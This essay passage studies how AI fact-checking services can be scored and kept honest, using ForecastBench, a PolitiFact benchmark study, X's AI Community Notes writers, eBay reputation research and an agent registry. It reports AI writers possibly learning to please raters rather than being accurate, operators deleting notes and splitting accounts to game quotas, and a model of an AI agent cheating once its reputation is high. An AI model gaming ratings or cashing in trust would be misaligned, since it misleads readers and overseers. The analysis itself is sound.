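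Another objection is that entrants may copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows to many of them. Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant submitting the market price unchanged would score about 71% on the Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi's system scored 76.6%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. However, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, whom others had singled out beforehand, each did significantly better than the price when tested alone.

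An AI system that copies a good source can still be useful to a reader who has not seen the source. But its score is partly due to the source, and the score will fall if the source disappears. A fact-checking service should therefore report how much better it scores than the first result of a web search.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions, and the general level of difficulty had risen. A service that adjusts its scores like this should also publish the raw ones, or readers may think that an unchanged system is getting worse.

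### Fifteen models and PolitiFact

Forecasting skill does not guarantee skill at checking facts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or indicate that they lacked enough information.

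The researchers scored them by macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of the rating that were correct with the share of claims deserving the rating that received it. Macro F1 is the average of the six ratings' F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1. Without search or other help, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six ratings were equally common.

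In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made Google's models worse, apparently because they rarely found useful pages. The largest gains came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which raised GPT-4o's score from 0.27 to 0.90.

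DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the article about the claim was among the top three results 96% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the rating. Search had a similar weakness, because between 44% and 59% of the answers from OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. These scores mostly show how well a model can look up an existing fact-check, which is useful but does not help with a claim that nobody has checked.

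The low scores are also hard to interpret. When the correct answer is "True", macro F1 counts "Mostly true" and "Pants on Fire" as equally wrong, though two careful people could easily disagree about whether a claim is "True" or "Mostly true". The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems people use now. A better test would have models judge new claims before any fact-checker publishes, as Full Fact's reporters did when they questioned chatbots about the Ryanair window.

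## A working example: AI writers in Community Notes

AI systems on the social network X have judged new posts under persistent names since September 2025, and anyone can download the scores. They do this through Community Notes, which X started in 2021 for human volunteers. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short correction with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate it. If enough of them find it helpful, X shows it below the post to everyone.

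To enter an AI writer, a developer needs an X account that isn't already a contributor and has a verified email address and phone number. The developer can use any model. Raters see a label in purple text on notes from these accounts. X gives all contributors, human or AI, an alias that usually includes a bird, and Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* explains that contributors cannot add anything about their background or motives.

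One of the most prolific AI writers has the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle. In October 2025 it proposed a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Raters never approved the note, so the public never saw it on the post. But contributors could see the draft, and a screenshot spread widely enough for Senator Ted Cruz to base a post on it, which he later deleted. The account eventually posted a correction. Anyone could use the alias to look up the account's other notes, but they could not find out who ran it or which model had made the mistake.

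### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If a simple majority decided which notes to show, the larger political camp could always win. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes how X's algorithm avoids this. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

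Here *μ* is a general baseline and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, and their product is positive when the two match. The algorithm learns the viewpoints from past ratings, and they turn out to correspond closely to left and right. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for its slant and its raters' generosity. To appear in public, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and a slant that is not too strong, and it must pass a few other checks. If only one side praises a note, that mostly raises the estimate of its slant and does little for *i*ₙ.

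The algorithm also marks down notes with few ratings, roughly as if every note began with nine ratings of zero. Suppose a note's ratings are on average 0.6 higher than the rest of the formula predicts. After 10 ratings its score is 0.6 × 10/19, or 0.32, and X keeps it hidden. After 20 similar ratings its score is 0.41, which is high enough for X to show it. Jøsang and Ismail's formula for sellers limits the effect of short records in much the same way, but it starts newcomers in the middle of the scale instead of at the bottom.

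Notes that clearly fail get the status "not helpful". The rest stay at "needs more ratings", and the status locks after two weeks. Only about 9% of notes reach the public.

### The admission test and the quota

The engineers who run the service set out the rules for AI writers in September 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). A new writer must pass three checks on its latest 50 notes before volunteers will rate any of its work:

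- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A program that detects harassment and abuse must clear at least 98% of them.
- Another program predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score better than the weakest fifth of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

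None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. A writer that made false claims in a neutral tone, with links to real but irrelevant pages, might well pass. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed the third check. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 went on to publish.

After admission, the number of notes that a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate. If raters find *H* of its notes helpful and *U* unhelpful, and leave *N* undecided, then

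hit rate = (*H* − *U*) / (*H* + *U* + *N*).

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

For hit rates between 10% and 15%, the daily quota is 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10). Suppose raters found 14 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and two unhelpful. Its hit rate is 12%, so it can submit 50 + 3,000 × 0.02 = 110 notes a day. If two of the undecided notes then become unhelpful, the hit rate drops to 10% and the quota to 50. A writer at 20% can submit ten times as many notes as one at 10%, and its notes succeed twice as often, so it can produce about 20 times as many useful notes.

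X calculates a writer's hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher of the two. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that it doesn't penalize writers for correcting obscure posts. New writers start with a quota of 10 notes a day. The quota can't exceed five times a writer's average daily output over the past month, which stops someone who writes few notes from suddenly submitting a large number.

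A writer's quota also falls to five notes a day if raters found three of its last five decided notes unhelpful. It falls to two a day if they found eight of the last ten unhelpful.

Writers can delete their notes, but deleted notes still count toward the hit rate. Otherwise, the writer with a 12% hit rate could delete 40 undecided notes, which would raise its rate to 12 out of 60, or 20%, and its quota to 500. Deletion can still help a little, because a note deleted before raters reach a decision can't become unhelpful and so is never subtracted from the numerator. If the writer in the example had deleted its two unhelpful notes in time, its hit rate would have been 14% and its quota 170.

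A good record also gives a writer access to more posts. X sorts posts into four feeds by how many users have requested a note, either formally or by asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Every writer gets the smallest feed, with about 430 posts a day. The largest has about 24,000, and posts reach it much sooner. To use it, a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the past 90 days.

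### How often AI notes succeed

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, launched a public tracker of AI notes for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In February, AI wrote about 23% of helpful notes, and Mantzarlis predicted the share would reach 50% by December. It did so in May, when Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of all visible notes over three weeks.

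X itself runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues measured its work from 2 to 29 June 2026. X stopped updating its code and models for those four weeks, so the figures describe a single configuration. The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no proposed note from a human and 30% had none from an AI system, which suggests that human and AI writers mostly cover different posts.

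One simple way to judge whether AI writers are better than humans is to compare how often their notes succeed. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, did this in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), using seven months of public data covering 423,915 notes, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. In *Briefing* (2026), DiResta counted the notes that X's own AI accounts had deleted.

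| Source | AI notes found helpful | Human notes found helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| DiResta, X's own AI accounts | about 9% | Not comparable |

By the first row, AI writers are twice as good as humans. By the second, they are clearly worse.

Part of the explanation is that Purnell's two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged, while humans can write about any post, and about 18% of the human notes said that the post was not misleading. The "human" group also included at least one automated account, because Purnell identified AI notes by the official route that their accounts had used to join. Indicator found that the most active contributor to Community Notes was connected to Web3 Antivirus, a security startup that posts automated warnings about cryptocurrency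 scams. The startup's website was the third most cited source among the notes that Purnell classed as human.

Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but the human notes often had more time to collect ratings. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes were written before the AI notes. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. If two equally good notes both get ratings 0.55 higher than the formula otherwise predicts, the one with 51 ratings scores 0.47 and X publishes it, while the one with 22 scores 0.39 and stays hidden.

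Li and Bakker therefore also analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. They then recalculated the notes' scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes qualified for publication, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

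When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI writer was probably a little better than the human volunteers it competed with, and its lower raw success rate was mostly due to its late start. It ran on GPT-5-mini and an old version of Grok, so today's AI writers may do better.

Purnell tried to correct for the shortage of ratings by excluding undecided notes. Among notes that reached a decision, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. But this leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes. Purnell estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked only enough ratings, and that 6,193 of them would have been found helpful if more volunteers had rated them. This assumes that the undecided notes were as good as those that reached a decision. Miller and colleagues point out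 that volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may be a weak sign that a note is unhelpful.

### Why the quota works on a machine

When X cuts an AI writer's quota, the loss falls on the person who runs it, not on the language model, and that person can change the system to win the quota back. Nathan Young, who wrote about building the first AI writer on the service, found that an early version produced too many poor notes. He added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric, and Purnell reports that the notes improved.

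The Community Writer has several such filters. One predicts whether a post is likely to get a helpful note. Others reject drafts that resemble recent failures or whose sources do not show the picture in the post. After submission, another program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful. The quota may not be the only reason for this filtering, because X's engineers also wanted to save volunteers' time, and nobody has tested how AI writers would behave without the quota.

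The emergency brake should limit bad writers while rarely affecting good ones. In Purnell's data, the seven most prolific AI writers each succeeded with more than 86% of their decided notes, while the worst writer succeeded with only 31.6%. If that writer's results were independent, the brake would hold it to five notes a day or fewer about 80% of the time. An average AI writer would trigger the brake about 1% of the time. Because the brake depends only on recent notes, it would also take effect quickly if an operator switched to a worse model.

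### Approval and truth

The hit rate measures whether people with different politics approve of a note, which is somewhat related to accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, though humans wrote those notes. Raters have also stopped some obvious AI errors, such as a note implying that Donald Trump was no longer president in September 2025.

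Raters are much less reliable at letting true notes through. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, looked at false posts about the American midterm elections in October 2026. It found that 93.1% had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI writer to correct them and met two obstacles (DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). Many government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has already published. On very partisan subjects, good evidence may not be enough to get a note approved. The Associated Press, law enforcement and California's governor all disputed a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt,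 a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Humans and AI systems both proposed notes on it, but raters approved none.

The hit rate discourages operators from writing notes on claims that divide raters. Suppose a writer with a 12% hit rate adds 20 accurate notes about disputed election claims to its usual 100, and raters split along party lines on all 20. Its hit rate falls to 10%, and it loses more than half its quota. The Community Writer's first filter discards 83% of the posts in the largest feed. The feed contains 73% of the posts that receive a helpful note from a human before filtering, and 56% afterwards.

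Raters can also reject a note for reasons other than accuracy. In Purnell's data, raters said the note was not needed in half of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, but the post was a joke. Raters called the note incorrect in just under a third of unhelpful ratings, at about the same rate for AI and human notes. They were less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative, and in both studies they gave AI notes more credit for good sources. AI writers' advantage therefore seems to come more from sources and tone than from being right more often.

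This is worrying if operators train their models on the ratings. X trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people had found helpful, and trained another model to predict whether a note would succeed. Both could get better at pleasing raters without getting better at finding the truth. To find out whether that has happened, someone would have to check a random sample of published notes against the evidence.

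### Six accounts with one owner

The hit rate is for an account, which may not correspond to one operator or one configuration. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that AI writers may change over time, use several accounts, or combine different ways of writing in one account. The Community Writer runs on several accounts, partly so that X can experiment on some without disturbing the others. Li and Bakker also used several. An operator with more than one account could submit its risky notes from one and keep a high hit rate on another.

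Some notes have no single author. Since February 2026, X has offered collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after volunteers suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions generally improved them, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim, but raters still approved collaborative notes less often than notes by humans or AI systems alone. X gives each version its own identifier, so readers of the data can at least tell which wording people rated.

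The aliases also hid who was writing most of the AI notes. In May 2026, Indicator believed that the leading AI accounts belonged to hobbyists and researchers. In June, Purnell wrote that the operators' identities were unknown and warned that a few of them could introduce a consistent bias. X's engineers then published their paper and the Community Writer's code, and DiResta reported in October that the six accounts running that code all belonged to X. In September, those accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of the notes that raters found helpful. Researchers had been able to download every note and rating for months without learning that X owned these accounts.

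Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator in May that the growing number of AI notes on X showed that people clearly valued them. Coleman also co-wrote the engineers' paper, in which they stress that the Community Writer passes the same admission test as everyone else, has the same quota and gets its posts through the same public interface. Volunteers still decide which of its notes appear.

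DiResta accepts that the volunteers are a real check, but thinks X has other advantages. Its engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while an outsider must pay for both, and few unpaid developers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. The rules add to this advantage. An account with many successful notes gets the largest feed, where posts arrive sooner, and can watch its ratings in real time, which helps it decide what to delete. When both X's accounts and another AI writer propose a note on a post, X's note comes first about 90% of the time.

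X also sets the quotas, chooses what goes into the feeds, maintains the scoring algorithm and evaluates its own writer. Its engineers found that the Community Writer had the highest success rate of any group, but only after leaving out notes with too few ratings. When DiResta counted every note, including deleted ones, X's accounts did about as well as other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific humans. Nobody has shown that X favours its own accounts. The data and code are public, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing if it does.

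The published code now lists the accounts X has used for the Community Writer. X could require the same disclosure from every other operator and calculate a single hit rate across each operator's accounts. However, someone with a second phone number could still pose as two people.

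## Making a bad record hard to escape or fake

An operator that can open a second account can abandon the bad record on its first, or use one account to praise the other. Online markets have struggled with both problems since the 1990s, and much of what economists know about reputations comes from those markets.

### What a good name is worth

Operators have little reason to protect a good record unless people treat them better for having one. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested this with the help of John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a net score of more than 2,000 good ratings and only one bad one. Swanson prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names.

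The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots listed under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% range for that estimate ran from slightly below zero to about 18%. Some bidders had bought from the dealer before, so they may have relied on their own experience instead of the ratings.

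Next, the researchers bought postcards from three of the new names and left one or two complaints about each. The complaints had no measurable effect on later sales, though this test had only 35 pairs of lots. At the time, eBay showed buyers only the number of good ratings minus the number of bad ones unless they clicked for more. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers didn't click. They cite evidence that the percentage of bad ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. If a verdict service puts its errors behind a link, probably few readers will see them.

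A first bad rating seems to matter more to sellers who are already doing well. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that their sales grew 5% a week before the first bad rating and shrank 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 43 instead of 163. The rating may not have caused the whole decline, because a seller whose service is getting worse will lose customers anyway. Later bad ratings came faster and did much less harm.

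Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu suggest that some may have come back under new names.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Dropping a damaged name and starting again under a new one is usually called whitewashing, though Hu and colleagues call it clean-slate laundering. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. After that group banished her too, she joined another and said she was dying of AIDS.

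Friedman and Resnick modeled how well a community can work when anyone can do this. People meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other person loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

When people can't change their names, a community can sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. This rule fails when people can change names freely, because a cheat can take a new name and be treated like any other newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then a single typing error or malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

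A better solution is to let veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, as a form of dues. Newcomers put up with it because they will become veterans. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 but must then start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the members leave each round and newcomers replace them, veterans must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable.

This arrangement reduces the average gain per round from 1 to about

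1 − *α* / (2 − *α*),

where *α* is the share of members who leave each round. With *α* at a tenth, the average gain is 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Free names therefore have a cost, and people who have done nothing wrong have to pay it.

Dues take many forms. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and traders of cards for the game *Magic* expected newcomers to send their cards first. For a new AI verdict service, the dues are the correct verdicts that readers ignore because they have never heard of the service.

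Dues are less wasteful when someone benefits from them. A new fact-checking service could check claims for a charity for free in its first few months, so that the charity would gain what the service gave up. If readers instead ignored the service for those months, nobody would gain.

### One operator with a thousand names

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to manipulate a system that counts identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that this is hard to prevent unless a central authority checks who is behind each identity.

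Requiring each newcomer to solve a difficult puzzle, to prove that it has its own computer, doesn't stop one participant from joining under many names. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve, so someone with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 members. Unless everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same time, even an ordinary computer can solve one after another under different names.

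Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't work either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker that already has five names can admit as many more as it likes. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, about half of the papers on the problem recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution.

A better formula for combining ratings can't solve the problem by itself. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) for any useful formula that depends only on who has rated whom and treats all names alike. An attacker can create one fake member for every real one and have the fakes rate one another exactly as the real members do. The fake copy of the most trusted member then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the formula must give it the same score.

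The solution is to stop treating all names alike and start the calculation from a few members whom the reader already trusts. The copies then get no credit, because none of the trusted members has rated them. But the result depends on which members the reader trusts.

Software makes these attacks much easier. A person running 1,000 accounts by hand would have to write 1,000 plausible sets of reviews, but a language model can write them in an afternoon.

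An operator can also fake a good record without fake reviews. Suppose it opens 1,024 fact-checking services, and each gives a different combination of answers to the same ten true-or-false questions. One of them will get all ten right. The operator closes the other 1,023 and advertises the remaining service, whose expected accuracy is 92% by Jøsang and Ismail's formula. Signatures and timestamps don't help the reader, since every verdict in that service's log is authentic.

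This can happen without any plan to deceive. If a company tries 20 services that are each right 80% of the time, and tests each on 50 different claims, the chance that at least one will score 90% or better is 63%. The company may sincerely believe it has found its best system.

Probation is also weaker against software than against human newcomers, because an operator can put a thousand names through the same six-month wait at once.

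### Flattering ratings and second-hand names

Ratings can be misleading even if every reviewer is a real customer. Resnick and colleagues report that eBay sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time. Many sellers were no doubt honest, but buyers also had reasons to keep quiet. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge buyers to leave bad ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because buyers feared getting one in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers.

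When nearly all ratings are good, small differences mean a lot. A seller with 97% good ratings gets bad ratings three times as often as a seller with 99%, though both scores sound excellent. A verdict service should therefore print the typical score for similar services next to its own. If the operator doesn't choose the experts who score a random sample of its verdicts, they have less reason to be polite than a buyer who wants a good rating in return.

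An operator can also buy a good record from someone else. Friedman and Resnick describe two models of this by the economist Steven Tadelis. In a model from 1999, skilled sellers can sell their names to less skilled ones, so customers can infer less about an owner's skill from a good name, though they can still infer something. In a model from 2000, owners can sell their names privately, which gives them a reason to behave well until the end.

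That second effect could be valuable. Cabral and Hortacsu found that eBay sellers received more bad ratings than usual just before they left, as one would expect if some had stopped trying. A ban on selling names would give people who are about to leave one less reason to keep trying.

If someone buys an AI service and leaves its configuration alone, the old record still applies. Even so, the log should show the date of the sale and the new owner's name, because the new owner may have different reasons to change the system or to sell its verdicts.

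### When a good name is worth cashing in

If an operator has earned its good record honestly, will the fear of losing it keep the operator honest? *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can abandon its name and start again. The agent's reputation consists of a score and the amount of evidence behind it, and both bring in business.

In each period, the agent chooses whether to stay honest. If it does, it earns a fee *f* on every pound of business and decides how much effort to make. If it cheats, it takes a share *θ* of the money customers have entrusted to it. It then pays the cost of starting again and has to rebuild its reputation from almost nothing.

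A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also gives the agent more to steal. In the simplest version of the model, where reputations change very slowly and there are no bonds, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*).

*β* is what a pound earned in the next period is worth to the agent today, so the right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee forever. Suppose a cheat can take 70% of the business and the honest fee is 6%. If *β* is 0.90, the fees are worth 60% of the business, which is less than the gain from cheating, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If *β* is 0.95, they are worth 120%, and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. An agent that cares more about the future is safer to trust with a lot of business.

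The formula shows only whether temptation is rising or falling. An agent whose temptation is rising may still do better by staying honest for now.

A fact-checking service can sell a false verdict, even though it doesn't usually hold its customers' money. A company with a dangerous product would pay more for "this product is safe" from a service with a million trusting readers than from one with a hundred. The same tension therefore applies, because a service becomes more worth bribing as more readers trust it.

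Gatta and colleagues then add a bond, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. If the bond is a fraction *κ* of the agent's business, and each pound of bond costs the agent *a* per period because it could have used the money elsewhere, temptation grows with reputation if

(*θ* − *κ*)(1 − *β*) + *aκ* > *f*.

In the example with *β* at 0.90, if *a* is 3%, a bond of more than about 14% of the agent's business reverses the effect, so that a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

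The bond also has drawbacks for honest agents. It ties up their money, and in the model a larger bond leads them to make less effort, because effort attracts new business, which is less profitable if it requires a larger bond. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating, and add that the market could pay interest on the deposit to reduce its cost.

If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger bond can make cheating more tempting for some agents. In the simplest version of the model, a larger bond never makes an honest agent cheat, but this depends on the assumption that the bond costs less than the agent's fees. Gatta and colleagues suspect that bonds above that limit could be counterproductive, and leave the question for later work.

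They also compare two ways to treat an agent after it cheats. Letting it continue under the same name with a lower score generally deters cheating less than making it start again with no record. With verdicts, this is because one false verdict barely changes the average of a long record. A service with 900 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones has an expected accuracy of 89.9%, which falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point if it sells one false verdict and someone exposes it. An average summarises honest mistakes well, but the service's page should report proven dishonesty separately. The service should also lose the benefit of its long record without being allowed to hide that record.

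### How large a bond has to be

In a simplified case, a fact-checking service earns £1,000 a month under a good name and £400 under a new one. Rebuilding a good name takes six months, and a new name costs £50. Somebody offers the service £10,000 for a false verdict, and there is a 50% chance that the bribe will be discovered. This case adds a chance of escaping the penalty, which a cheat always incurs in the model of Gatta and colleagues.

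If the service gets caught, it loses £600 a month for six months and pays £50 for a new name, a total of £3,650. It gets caught only half the time, so the expected cost of losing its reputation is £1,825, far too little to make it refuse £10,000.

With a bond *B* that the service forfeits when caught, cheating stops being worthwhile if

0.5 × (£3,650 + *B*) > £10,000,

so the bond must exceed £16,350. If the service could rebuild its name in one month, it would lose only £650 besides the bond, and the bond would have to exceed £19,350. These figures ignore discounting. If the service cared less about later months, the bond would have to be slightly larger.

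| Time to rebuild a good name | Chance of getting caught | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | £16,350 |
| 1 month | 50% | £19,350 |
| 6 months | 90% | £7,461 |
| 6 months | 10% | £96,350 |

The chance of getting caught matters far more than the time it takes to rebuild a reputation. Without a bond, rebuilding would have to take more than 33 months to deter the bribe. Checking more verdicts is probably a better use of money than adding hurdles for newcomers, and it also finds honest mistakes.

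An honest service would have to deposit the same £16,350. If it could have earned 5% a year on that money, the bond would cost it about £68 a month. That is 7% of the income of a service with a good reputation and 17% of the income of a new one. The new service would also have to raise the deposit, which is more than three years' income.

Letting the bond grow with the service's readership would be fairer, since nobody is likely to pay £10,000 for a false verdict that hardly anyone will read. But the bond has to cover more than one bribe if the service could sell several false verdicts before anyone noticed.

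### A public registry full of fake reviews

An open reputation system for AI agents has been running on Ethereum, a public blockchain, since January 2026. It follows a draft standard by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, which is meant to let agents from different organisations find and trust one another. The draft envisages tasks from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, with stronger checks when more is at risk. It has three parts:

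- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token links to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The **Reputation Registry** records the scores that clients give an agent. A client can attach evidence, such as proof that it paid for the work.
- The **Validation Registry** is meant to record independent checks. For example, a validator could put down a bond and run the job again, or supply a hardware attestation.

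Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and ratings on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them. People deciding whether to trust an agent therefore had only the ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
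| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers who appeared to be Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

At these prices, 1,000 ratings on Base cost $2.70. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account and rate the agent from there. An owner can also use fake accounts to give a rival bad ratings.

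It took few fake ratings to inflate a score. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, cites a finding that a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90 out of 100. On all three blockchains, more than 98% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a particular task.

Names were also easy to get. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents at once, and the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents there. Because the token is transferable and ratings are attached to the agent's number, an owner can sell an agent together with its reputation.

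Some of the reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged may have been real customers who happened to behave alike. Few of the registered agents offered a working service, so the results may reflect the behavior of speculators more than that of a busy market. But a verdict service that relied on these ratings today would give its readers almost no information.

An early draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback. That would have made it harder to smear a rival, but a dishonest agent could have authorised only fake clients of its own. Requiring proof of payment is a better filter, but an operator can still pay itself and get most of the money back.

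### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verified operators | Returning under a new name, or posing as many people | Somebody has to check identities, and some honest people need to hide theirs |
| Probation | Returning quickly after misconduct | Honest newcomers have to wait, while software can put many names through at once |
| Entry fees | Creating names in bulk | They exclude honest people with little money |
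| Bonds | Cheating and then leaving | They tie up honest operators' money, and somebody has to judge misconduct |
| Weighted raters | Faking reviews | Somebody has to decide whose ratings count |

Only verifying operators, of these measures, directly addresses the problem that one party can have many names. A registry would have to identify the people who own a service, since one person can set up a dozen companies.

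Some fact-checkers have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example if they live under a government that jails its critics. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to give each person one permanent pseudonym without revealing who has which. In their analogy, the applicant writes the pseudonym on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, confirms that they have not applied before, and signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can now prove that the pseudonym is genuine, but the intermediary has never seen it. Cryptography can replace the envelope and carbon paper. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, examines a similar idea as a way to reduce abuse in online discussions.

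This scheme prevents whitewashing and Sybil attacks as long as the intermediary does its job and people don't borrow one another's identities. But readers can't find out who owns a pseudonymous service or what its owner's interests are, so they have reason to trust it less than a named one.

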